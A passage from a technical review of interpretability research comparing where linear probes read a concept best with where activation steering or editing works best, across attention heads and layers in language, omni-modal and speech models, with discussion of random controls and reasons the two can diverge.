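Izawa and colleagues rank heads within a single layer. They find the attention layer after which the direction of the persona's mean difference in the residual stream stabilizes. They then score each head by the dot product of its contribution with that layer's overall steering vector. The score is high when the head accounts for much of the vector. Three heads stood out in each of two models, and steering only those heads produced the persona with less incoherence than steering the residual stream. In the *LocUS*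 tests, this method usually had weak effects, though it did best on toxicity in deepseek-7b, lowering it to 1.6%.

*LocUS* doesn't compare its heads with randomly chosen ones. Its vectors have roughly the same total length as those used to steer every layer, so concentrating them on about 40 heads pushes each head much harder. Steering 40 random heads equally hard might also beat steering every layer. The results are good evidence that the heads *LocUS* picks work better with mean-difference vectors than ITI's do, but not that they are the best heads, or even better than random ones.

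### Direct contribution to the next token

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* does include controls for its choice of heads. In its prompts, the system message should override a conflicting user message, such as one that asks for a different language. The method ranks heads by direct logit attribution, which splits a token's score into the parts that each head adds directly. The contribution of prompt token t through head h to the score of the next token y is

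c = r_y · W_h(α_t v_t).

The value vector v_t is the information the head takes from token t, and α_t is the head's attention weight on that token. The matrix W_h maps the weighted value vector into the residual stream, and r_y is the direction that raises the score of y. The method sums c over each instruction and selects the heads where the total for the user instruction is larger than the total for the system instruction. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors by 3.5 in the system instruction and by 0.25 in the user instruction. Because c is proportional to v_t, this edit scales exactly the contributions used in the ranking. A probe's accuracy has no such direct link to the effect of adding a vector.

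Direct attribution ignores a head's influence through later layers. A second ranking, gradient times activation, includes this influence by replacing r_y with the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to the layer's attention output.

The table averages the results over four prompt formats in Llama-3.1-8B. An output counts as collapsed if it keeps repeating the same phrase.

| Heads edited | Followed the system instruction | Collapsed outputs |
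|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Selected by direct attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half of all heads | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Heads that direct attribution left out | 9.8% | 0.38% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the ranking, because editing the heads it left out achieved almost nothing. But editing every head worked slightly better than editing only the selected ones, so the benefit of selection was fewer collapsed outputs, which were rare anyway. Gradient times activation gave nearly the same results as direct attribution, which suggests that effects through later layers made little difference to the choice of heads.

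The random half is harder to interpret. A random half of all heads contains, on average, half of the selected heads, and this one achieved 72% of their gain. The paper describes it only as randomly sampled, so it may be a single draw, and its heads may not come from the same layers as the selected ones.

### Risk of disrupting attention

A ranking can pick heads that have a large effect but are poor places to steer. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector r to a head's queries, the vectors compared with each token's key to determine how much attention the token gets. Steering with strength λ changes token j's attention score by λ(r · k_j)/√d, where k_j is the token's key and d is the dimension of the vectors. Attention then shifts toward tokens whose keys align with r, possibly away from tokens needed for the answer. In one example,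 a steered model's response claimed that the price of a pizza was missing, though the question stated it.

Their risk score estimates this danger for each head. They call the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention the focus tokens, and the rest the tail. Let Δk be the difference between the keys of a focus token and a tail token. The score is

R = rᵀΣr / ‖r‖²,

where Σ is the average of ΔkΔkᵀ over many such pairs. A head scores high if a steering vector of fixed length would greatly change the gap between its focus and tail tokens.

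Luo and colleagues found that intervening on the heads with the highest risk increased truthfulness more than intervening on the heads whose mean differences best separated true from false answers, a criterion close to probe accuracy. Intervening on the highest-risk heads also did more damage to other abilities. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B at one fixed strength. Truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score that combines truth and informativeness, and the last column is average accuracy on commonsense and arithmetic questions.

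| Heads steered | Truthfulness | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| The 20% with the highest risk | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| The other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| The 20% with the highest risk, using corrected vectors | 53.5 | 66.9 |

Steering the riskiest fifth of heads lowered performance on the other tasks by about 3.5 points for each point of truthfulness gained, compared with 1.3 points for the remaining heads. The corrected vectors leave out the directions that most strongly shift attention from focus to tail tokens. With those vectors, the loss from steering the same risky heads was only 0.8 points per point gained, which makes them the better place to steer. The best heads to steer therefore depend on the vector, as they did with Wang and Veitch's optimized edits.

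Their full method therefore steers every head and uses the risk score only to choose which vectors to correct, namely those at the riskiest fifth of heads. This gave 64.1 for truthfulness and 62.6 on the other tasks. In a control, they shortened the vectors at the risky heads to the same lengths as the corrected ones but left their directions unchanged. Truthfulness was almost identical at 64.5, but accuracy on the other tasks fell to 36.4. The correction therefore preserved accuracy on those tasks by removing harmful directions, not by steering more gently.

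### Learning which heads to choose

LoFiT (Yin et al., 2024) learns which heads to select through training. It multiplies each number in every head's output by 1 + a, where a is a trained value that starts near zero. A penalty keeps most of these values small. LoFiT then selects the 3% of heads whose values have the largest norm, discards the multipliers, and trains one constant vector for each selected head.

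Training the final vectors the same way for every selection rule removes the problem of noisy mean differences. The table gives average accuracy over three models and three tasks.

| How the heads were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest trained multipliers (LoFiT) | 73.4% |
| Most accurate probes | 71.9% |
| Largest trained vectors | 69.9% |
| Random | 69.4% |
| All from layers with the best probes | 67.2% |

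The learned ranking beat both the probe ranking and random choice in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Its average lead was 4 points over random choice but only 1.5 points over the probe ranking. Each result is an average of two training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise. Choosing the heads with the largest trained vectors was barely better than random choice, so learning which heads to select does not guarantee a good selection.

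Yin and colleagues also tried drawing equal numbers of random heads from every layer, and drawing more from layers that seemed important. Both did worse than drawing at random from the whole model, so the 69.4% comes from the strongest of their random controls.

### When random heads steer just as well

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested head rankings against many random sets of heads in models that take images as well as text. Researchers often rank heads in these models by how much each head attends to the part of an image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag built 12 versions of this ranking for Qwen3-VL-8B, varying the question's wording, the tokens whose attention they measured and the source of the images. They then took the top 100 heads from each version.

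To test steering, they gave the model a grid of four photos and forced the selected heads to attend to one photo. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photo, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. They compared each selected set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer and shared none with the selected set.

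None of the 12 selected sets of heads steered significantly better than the random sets it was compared with. One typical set scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, although their heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. How much the random heads normally attended to images did not explain the differences either.

The rankings had still found heads that the model relied on more than random ones, even though redirecting their attention worked no better. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image at all, blocking two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more on relevant images than on irrelevant ones. That difference averaged close to zero for random sets, and both selected sets exceeded all 250 of them.

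### What a sound random control needs

These scores vary so much that comparing a selected set with one random set provides almost no evidence that the selected heads are better. The selected set that came closest to beating its controls scored 0.173, while its random sets averaged −0.086. Two of the 20 random sets matched or beat it, so a comparison with only one of them would have made the selected heads look better than random nine times out of ten. Even a set no better than random will beat a single random set about half the time. Two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set.

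The remedy is to draw many random sets and report where the selected set ranks among them. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). With 20 random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for a single test at the usual 5% level. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 rankings to test. After correcting for that, the smallest p-value must be about 0.004 or lower, which requires at least 239 random sets, so they drew 250 for the two most promising rankings.

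The random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads, so that the comparison tests the choice of heads rather than the choice of layers. They should not include any of the selected heads. The vectors for each random set should be made the same way as those for the selected heads, preferably by training.

Steering strength is the hardest part to equalize. Tuning it only for the selected heads biases the comparison against the random ones, and vectors of equal length can still have very different side effects. It is fairer to test each set of heads at several strengths and compare steering effects where the side effects are equal.

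Using one fixed strength can also hide a real advantage. Kadir and Sonntag's main test changed the attention scores by 10,000 before the model converted them into weights. At that setting, every steered head puts practically all its attention on the chosen photo and none on the text, whatever it would normally do. In a small pilot they changed the scores by only 3, which still favours the chosen photo about 400-fold over the rest of the image but leaves some attention for the text. Three of the four selected sets then beat all five random sets, and one scored 0.869, against an average of −0.103 for the random sets. Five random sets cannot give a p-value below 1/6, so the pilot does not establish that the selected heads are better at gentler strengths, but it greatly weakens the case for generalizing from the negative result at full strength.

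## Is the layer that a probe reads best also the best layer to steer?

Studies of earlier models had already found that the layers where a property is readable can differ from the layers where the model uses it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. Linear probes could tell singular nouns from plural ones almost perfectly at every layer. But erasing that information from the noun impaired BERT's choice between verb forms such as "goes" and "go" only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position impaired the choice only after layer 9. By then BERT had evidently passed the information on, so what remained readable at the noun no longer affected the answer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found a related mismatch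 in the small model Pythia-70M, where only some of the internal features that mark plural nouns influence the verb.

In studies of steering, the layer with the most accurate probe is seldom the best one to steer. The loss of effect from steering there varies widely. In one set of experiments, steering at the probe's layer usually produced about three quarters of the best available effect, but in another model it produced almost none.

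### Emotion steering in three models

Wang and colleagues compared reading with steering in three omni-modal models, which accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 examples of five emotions across the three kinds of input and trained linear probes at every layer to identify the emotion. To steer, they took the mean difference between examples of one emotion and neutral examples, removed two directions that dominate the whole dataset, and added the resulting vector at a single layer while the model responded to neutral prompts. In the main experiments, the vector was 12% as long as the activation. They measured the steering effect as the rise in the probability, estimated by a separate classifier, that the response expressed the emotion.

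In a test on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, each of the 28 layers was steered separately toward joy, anger and sadness, which took 16,800 responses. Steering worked best at layer 18 for joy (a rise of 0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). It had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27, although the most accurate probe was at layer 27, the last one.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer with the best probe | Layer with the strongest steering | Distance | Correlation |
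|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues had decided that a correlation below 0.30 would indicate a dissociation. None of the three correlations is that low, so their conclusion is based on the distance between the peaks in every model. The correlations show a moderate tendency for steering to work better where probes are more accurate.

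The distance between peaks can be misleading when one of the curves is nearly flat around its peak. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering was strongest at layer 20, seven layers before probe accuracy peaked, but probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum there. Choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best probe accuracy would therefore have given a good steering layer in this model. The same rule would fail in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked nine layers before steering did.

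The probes were also trained on either sound or images and then tested on text. Their average accuracy, which peaked at layer 27, was about 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. This accuracy measures how well an emotion's representation carries over from one kind of input to another, but the steering experiments used only text. A probe trained and tested on text might have peaked at a different layer.

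MiniCPM adds little to the evidence because emotion steering barely worked in it. When Wang and colleagues steered four of its layers at once toward joy, the probability of joy rose by 0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.122. The same procedure raised it by 0.549 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.415 in Phi-4. If steering has no clear effect in a model, noise may determine which layer shows the largest effect.

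Wang and colleagues also observe that the best steering layers all lie between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best probes are scattered over most of its depth. They call the steering band an architectural invariant, but three data points are too few to support that term, because three layers drawn at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six, and more often if steering never works in the first and last few layers.

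### The 26-fold gap

The study most prominently reports that steering Qwen2.5-Omni toward joy is about 26 times as effective in the right place as at the layer with the best probe. The table shows the results behind this comparison, each from 30 prompts. The last column gives the change from a random vector of the same length at the same layers.

| Layers steered | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
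|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The figure of 26 comes from dividing the first row by the third, so it compares steering four layers with steering one. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 gives a ratio of about 7. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the position of the layers still accounts for most of the gap. They are right if the gap is measured as a ratio, because steering three more layers multiplies the effect by only another 3.6. In absolute terms, the extra layers contribute more, adding 0.40 to the probability of joy, compared with 0.13 from moving the intervention from layer 27 to layer 18.

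Even the sevenfold ratio is uncertain. The interval for layer 18 extends just below zero, and if the errors in the two single-layer results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.06 to 0.32. The ratio is more uncertain than the difference, because steering at layer 27 had no more effect than a random vector, and if the true effect there is zero, the ratio is meaningless.

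The sweep over all 28 layers is better evidence that the position matters. It used 100 responses for each combination of layer, emotion and strength, and the effect on joy was again strongest at layer 18 and almost absent in the last three layers. The effect of steering at layer 27 was 0.021, or 14% of the 0.152 at layer 18, and the true effect may be zero. Using probe accuracy to choose a single layer to steer in this model would have been a serious mistake, though the loss is better described as nearly all of the effect than as a factor of 26.

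Steering several layers can help for reasons unrelated to which layer is best. Wang and colleagues tested 12 pairs of layers, and for joy, steering both layers had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects in eight pairs. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the researchers used a probe's weights as a steering vector. They chose layer 9 because probes for all their topics were close to their best there. Steering a single layer did not change the model's behaviour because the shift faded within a few layers, but when they steered a range of layers, the shift lasted until the output. A large gap between steering several layers and steering one therefore does not show whether the probe picked a bad layer.

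### A worked example with truthfulness

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and steering at ten layers in each of three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, their probes classified answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. The steering effect is the increase, in nats, in the true answer's log probability relative to that of the most probable false answer. They steered with mean differences, but the AUROC at each layer comes from the best of several probe directions.

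They do not calculate how well the AUROC predicts the steering effect across layers, but their figures for each layer make this possible. The next table covers truthfulness in LLaMA. Its ranks, and all the later rank correlations and shares of the steering effect retained, are new calculations from their figures.

| Layer | AUROC | Rank by AUROC | Steering effect | Rank by steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
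| 4 | 0.886 | 10 | −0.016 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 9 | 0.309 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 6 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 3 | 0.427 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 1 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 2 | 0.194 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 4 | 0.117 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 5 | 0.065 | 7 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 7 | 0.041 | 8 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 8 | 0.011 | 9 |

Layers 8 and 28 show the problem most clearly. Their probes have almost the same AUROC (0.931 and 0.937), but steering at layer 8 has 28 times the effect of steering at layer 28. After layer 14, the probe gets only a little worse, while the steering effect falls almost to zero. A high AUROC in the second half of this model therefore doesn't indicate that steering will work there.

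Even so, the two rankings are related. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 74, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 74/990, or about 0.55. Steering at layer 14, where the probe is best, would give an effect of 0.333, which is 73% of the best effect, 0.455 at layer 10.

### The other five cases

Sadeghi and Becker ran the same sweep for sentiment, using probes that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. To measure steering, they cut each review short, added "Overall, the experience was", and checked how much the steering vector raised the log-odds of a positive word over a negative one.

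| Concept and model | Layer with the best probe | Layer with the strongest steering | Rank correlation | Share of best effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 14 | 10 | 0.55 | 73% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 | 14 | 0.50 | 94% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 | 21 | 0.45 | 68% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 14 | 28 | 0.31 | 75% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 | 28 | 0.53 | 77% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 | 24 | 0.84 | 76% |

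The layer that the probe reads best is never the best of the ten layers to steer, but steering there always has a useful effect. The correlation between probe performance and steering effect across layers is a poor predictor of how much effect is lost by steering at the probe's best layer. For sentiment, the correlation is 0.84 in Gemma and only 0.31 in LLaMA, yet both models keep almost the same share of the strongest effect. In LLaMA, the best layer for the probe is 14 layers away from the best layer for steering, but little effect is lost because steering works about equally well at every tested layer from 16 onward.

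Some of these shares depend on tiny differences in AUROC. For sentiment in Qwen, layers 16 and 18 both score 0.967. Sadeghi and Becker list layer 18 as the best, and steering there keeps 77% of the effect, but steering at layer 16 would have kept only 49%. For sentiment in LLaMA, layer 14 scores 0.003 higher than layer 16. When Sadeghi and Becker chose each layer's probe direction on one half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, layer 16 scored 0.002 higher, and steering there would have kept 98%. The confidence intervals of the leading layers overlap in every case, so the data don't reliably identify a single best layer for reading.

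The positive correlations for sentiment also depend heavily on the earliest layers, where neither probing nor steering works well. Without the three earliest layers in the sweep, the rank correlation falls from 0.31 to −0.50 in LLaMA and from 0.53 to about −0.4 in Qwen. So among the layers that someone would seriously consider, those with better probes tended to be worse for steering. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the correlation instead rises from 0.55 to 0.89. These figures are imprecise because only seven layers remain, but they show that the correlation over the whole network can be very different from the correlation among its better layers.

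Most of the best steering layers in this sweep also fall outside the band that Wang and colleagues found, which runs from 48% to 74% of the model's depth, with the last layer at 100%. Steering works best at 32% to 45% for truthfulness, and at 90% for sentiment in both LLaMA and Qwen. Only sentiment in Gemma, at 51%, falls inside the band. Since LLaMA and Qwen each have very different best layers for the two concepts, the best place to steer can't depend on the model's architecture alone.

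### Layers with different side effects

These comparisons between layers have a weakness that could change how the layers rank. Sadeghi and Becker equalize the side effect on neutral sentences only among vectors at the same layer. At each layer, they allow as much side effect as the mean difference produces at a standard strength, which is 10% of the activation's length in LLaMA and Qwen. The layers are therefore matched on relative strength, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, rather than on side effects.

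For truthfulness in LLaMA, the permitted side effect is 0.0004 nats at layer 4, 0.0013 at layer 14 and 0.0062 at layer 28. Steering at layer 28 has almost no effect on truthfulness, even with a permitted side effect nearly five times that at layer 14. Equal side effects would therefore widen the gap between these two layers.

Correcting for side effects could reverse the result for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker note that for small interventions, the side effect grows with the square of the strength. If the steering effect grows in proportion to the strength, reducing the side effect by a factor of 4.8 cuts the steering effect by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. Suppose the side effects of sentiment steering in LLaMA grow with depth as they do for truthfulness. Weakening the intervention at layer 28 until its side effect matches layer 14's would then lower its steering effect from 1.135 to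 about 0.52, compared with 0.849 at layer 14. Layer 14, which has the better probe, would then also be the better of the two to steer.

This is only a rough projection, but it shows why a table of steering effects by layer is not enough to determine which layer is best. Someone who can tolerate only a small disturbance to other behaviour may prefer a different layer from someone who wants the largest possible effect.

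### Readable everywhere, or readable in the wrong place

Probe accuracy cannot be used to rank layers if it is perfect at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports this problem in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. A probe that used the full activation was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, although intervening had by far its clearest effect at layer 5. The researchers then tried a weaker probe that read only the activation's position along the direction used for the intervention. This probe was also 100% accurate at layer 5, and its accuracy fell to about 68% in the second half of the model. This result narrowed the search to the first 16 layers but did not single out layer 5.

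Probes can also read a property best at layers where a change has no later effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. The model played both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with speakers ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The speakers never stated their credentials, so the model had to infer its partner's level from how they wrote. Probes identified that level most accurately at layer 8 of 80, where they were right 79% of the time (chance was 25%). By layer 40, they were close to chance.

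Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations at one layer. They measured the fraction of that difference that reached the end of the model. This fraction was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and more than 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Steering at the layer with the best probe would apparently have had almost no effect, while layers where the probe barely worked passed on almost all of the change.

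Okamoto and Sarti measured the result with another expertise probe in the last layer, where expertise is hard to decode, which weakens the measurement. A change made late in the model also passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. Two checks help to answer these concerns. The effect of a random vector of the same length showed no comparable rise with depth, and late changes replaced about one in three of the model's five most probable next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. These checks don't show that the model's answers became better suited to an expert or a beginner, which a steering experiment would need to test. Okamoto and Sarti describe their study, which used one model and a small artificial set of conversations, as an initial demonstration.

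### Speech models

Results from speech recognition make a general rule even less likely. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* trained probes on the speech-to-text models Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 to identify the speaker's sex, age group and accent. It then steered recordings from a group with more transcription errors toward a group with fewer. It ranked the layers once by probe accuracy and once by the largest error reduction from steering at any strength, and reported four correlations between the two rankings.

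| Model and attribute | Steering vector | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | Mean difference | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Whisper, sex | Probe weights | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| HuBERT, age, first dataset | Mean difference | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| HuBERT, age, second dataset | Probe weights | 0.51 | 0.01 |

These figures show that ranking layers by probe accuracy can be useful for choosing where to steer with one model and attribute, and useless with another. The negative correlation is weak enough to be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that layers with more accurate probes are worse to steer.

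Steering hardly helped any of the three models. In the 22 settings that the researchers selected for a second run, the steered group's error rate never fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Measurements of such small effects are noisy, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. Noise could therefore explain the two results for Whisper, but it would not easily produce a correlation of 0.64. The p-values for HuBERT may still be too low, because neighbouring layers usually have similar scores and so don't count as fully independent observations.

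The study also shows that a probe can be a misleading check on whether steering has worked. Steering Wav2Vec2 on recordings of men raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%, but the error rate for those recordings did not fall and may have risen slightly.

### How much a probe still predicts

The weakest of the four claims about prediction is that a probe picks a better layer than chance. It held in all six of Sadeghi and Becker's cases. Steering at a layer drawn at random from their ten would achieve 33% to 64% of the best effect on average, depending on the case, and steering at the layer with the best probe always achieved more. But the claim failed in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the probe selected one of the few layers in which steering does nothing.

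A random layer is also a weak baseline. Before running their experiments, Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model. Steering at that layer would have kept an average of 78% of the best effect across the six cases, compared with 77% at the layer with the best probe. On average, probing every layer would have gained nothing over this fixed choice, although the probe's layer did better for sentiment in Qwen and the fixed layer did better for truthfulness in Gemma.

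The second claim, that steering tends to work better where probes are more accurate, holds often but not always. The correlation was positive in all nine cases from the two studies of language and omni-modal models, but it ranged from 0.31 to 0.84, and it can vanish in speech models. The third claim, that the layer with the best probe is also the best one to steer, was false in all nine cases. None of these studies tests the fourth claim, that a probe can find the best layer for an individual prompt, because they all combine many prompts into a single curve.

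A probe is more useful for choosing a few layers to try than for choosing a single layer. If someone steered at each of the three layers with the highest AUROC in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep and kept the best, they would get at least 94% of the best effect in five of the six cases and 77% in the sixth, sentiment in Qwen. Three random layers would give 65% to 94% on average. Hundia and colleagues found a similar improvement when they ranked layers by how well the examples separate along the steering vector. Using one layer gave a median of 83% of the best gain, and using three gave 97%. Some researchers no longer expect the same layer to be best for both detection and steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC to choose the layer for detecting a behaviour and selects the layers for steering separately.

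## Why can the place that reveals information differ from the place where it can be changed?

A probe reads activations that the model produced by itself, and causal tracing puts such activations back. An edit or a steering vector adds something new, so the two kinds of result can disagree even when both are correct. Override explains why an intervention can work at a site that scored badly. The other explanations cover interventions that failed at sites that scored well, and more than one of them can hold in the same model.

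### An edit can override other layers

Hase and colleagues suggested that ROME can change facts at layers where the trace is weak because its edit overrides what other layers add, without having to remove it. The final answer depends on the running sum in the residual stream. Suppose six layers each raise the score of "Seattle" by 1 relative to "Paris". An edit that adds 7 in favour of "Paris" changes the answer, whether it is made in one of those six layers or in a seventh that contributed nothing.

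Override fits the finding that ROME succeeds often at almost every layer, and that optimized edits succeed even at random attention heads. But neither result shows that the original contributions are still present after the edit. If location hardly matters because of override, it should matter more when edits are small. Hase and colleagues tested fine-tuning that limited how far each weight could move, and the tracing effect still barely predicted success in most of their tests. The limit may have been too loose to prevent override, so this result is only weak evidence against the explanation.

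### Edits through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more specific way an edit can succeed at a site that plays no part in the behaviour. The paper studies patching that replaces only an activation's component along one direction, v, with the same component from another prompt.

Patching can change a model's answer by using information that the model does not otherwise use to activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the fact, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second does affect the answer, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, from a prompt with activation (−1, 0) into one with activation (1, 0). The difference between the two activations is (−2, 0), and its component along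 v is (−1, −1), so the patched activation is (0, −1). The second number is now −1 instead of 0, which changes the answer.

Such a patch has an equivalent weight edit. Let x be the input to an MLP's second matrix W on the first prompt and y the input on the other, with v of length 1. Patching changes the output from Wx to Wx + ((y − x)·v)Wv. The edited matrix

W + c(Wv)xᵀ, with c = ((y − x)·v)/(x·x),

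gives exactly the same output for x, and the added term is rank one, like the term ROME adds. Makelov and colleagues used this link to explain why fact editing and fact localization disagree. A rank-one edit can exist in a layer that does nothing to recall the fact. That doesn't show that every successful edit at a weakly traced layer works through a dormant direction, and some may simply outweigh the other layers through pathways the model uses all the time.

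### Information that the model does not use

A probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the output. In BERT, for example, a probe could still read whether a noun was singular or plural at the noun's position after the model had stopped using that information there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect inside a single layer.

They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a probe at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then split the probe's score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the prompt, so h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ. The probe's score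 is approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), where w contains the probe's weights, and the size of w·dᵢ measures the probe's sensitivity to feature i.

They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by this sensitivity, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in fᵢ. The rank correlation was 0.10. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 of the probe's top features were not among the 100 to which the output is most sensitive.

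They then removed sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation, and counted how often the answer switched. Removing 54 features from the top of both rankings ("shared" features) switched 27% of answers. They report 6% for features that rank highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The 27% is the most favourable figure, since removing 16 shared features switched only 13%. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller, with 12.2% of answers switching for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

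The next table compares sets of 16 features, with results averaged over five runs. The last column shows how far the removal moved the probe's score, relative to its size.

| Features removed | Answers switched | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
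| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as far as the shared features did, but switched half as many answers. The set that did best also came from the probe, but Tiwari and colleagues chose its features by how active they were as well as by their alignment. Removing the whole probe direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what this probe reads. However, the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the influential features.

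The meaning of the influential features is also uncertain. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy when the model was instructed to deceive fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence that a statement is true, but removing features that merely favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

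### Probes that are accurate everywhere

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, probes distinguished 250 prompts about navigation from 250 about logical expressions with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, so their accuracy could not be used to rank the layers. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to vocabulary. Navigation prompts contain words such as "left" and "forward", and logic prompts contain words such as "True" and "and", so a probe can separate them perfectly at any layer that still carries traces of the words.

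The intervention removed the activation's component along one direction, the mean difference between text tokens and image tokens. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. At layer 20, it changed accuracy on navigation by only 0.8 points, although the probe at that layer was just as accurate.

The weaker probe, which read only the activation's position along that direction, did little to solve the problem. It averaged 94% over layers 0 to 6, which include the important layer, and 98% over layers 7 to 15. Probes that read the position along one of 22 random directions were nearly as good, and the chosen direction was never more than 1.5 standard deviations better than them in any of these layers. The difference between the tasks was evidently detectable along almost any direction.

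A harder comparison, such as navigation prompts that use the same words but have different answers, might have separated the layers. Saturation cannot explain every mismatch, though. The emotion probes in Qwen2.5-Omni scored far below the maximum, and they still pointed to a layer where steering had almost no effect.

### Too little computation left

In the last layers, a model may represent a concept clearly but have little computation left through which a change could influence the output. Wang and colleagues looked for this in Qwen2.5-Omni with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer to rank all tokens as possible next words.

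They ran 30 prompts for each of three emotions and recorded the layer at which the word for the emotion first entered the top 50. The median was layer 23. Before that layer, the word typically ranked around ten-thousandth, and at layer 23 it jumped to first or second place. They report that steering works best at layer 19 and that the probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20. Steering would then peak first, the probe would level off next, and the emotion word would reach the top ranks last. Steering at layer 27 would fail because the model has already selected a word by then.

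The order of the first two steps depends on steering strength. Layer 19 is an aggregate of a peak at layer 18 with weaker steering and one at layer 20, where the probe levelled off, with stronger steering. Before running the test, Wang and colleagues predicted that the steering peak would be at most four layers from the layer where the word appears. The distance was exactly four using the aggregate, but would have been five using the peak for weaker steering.

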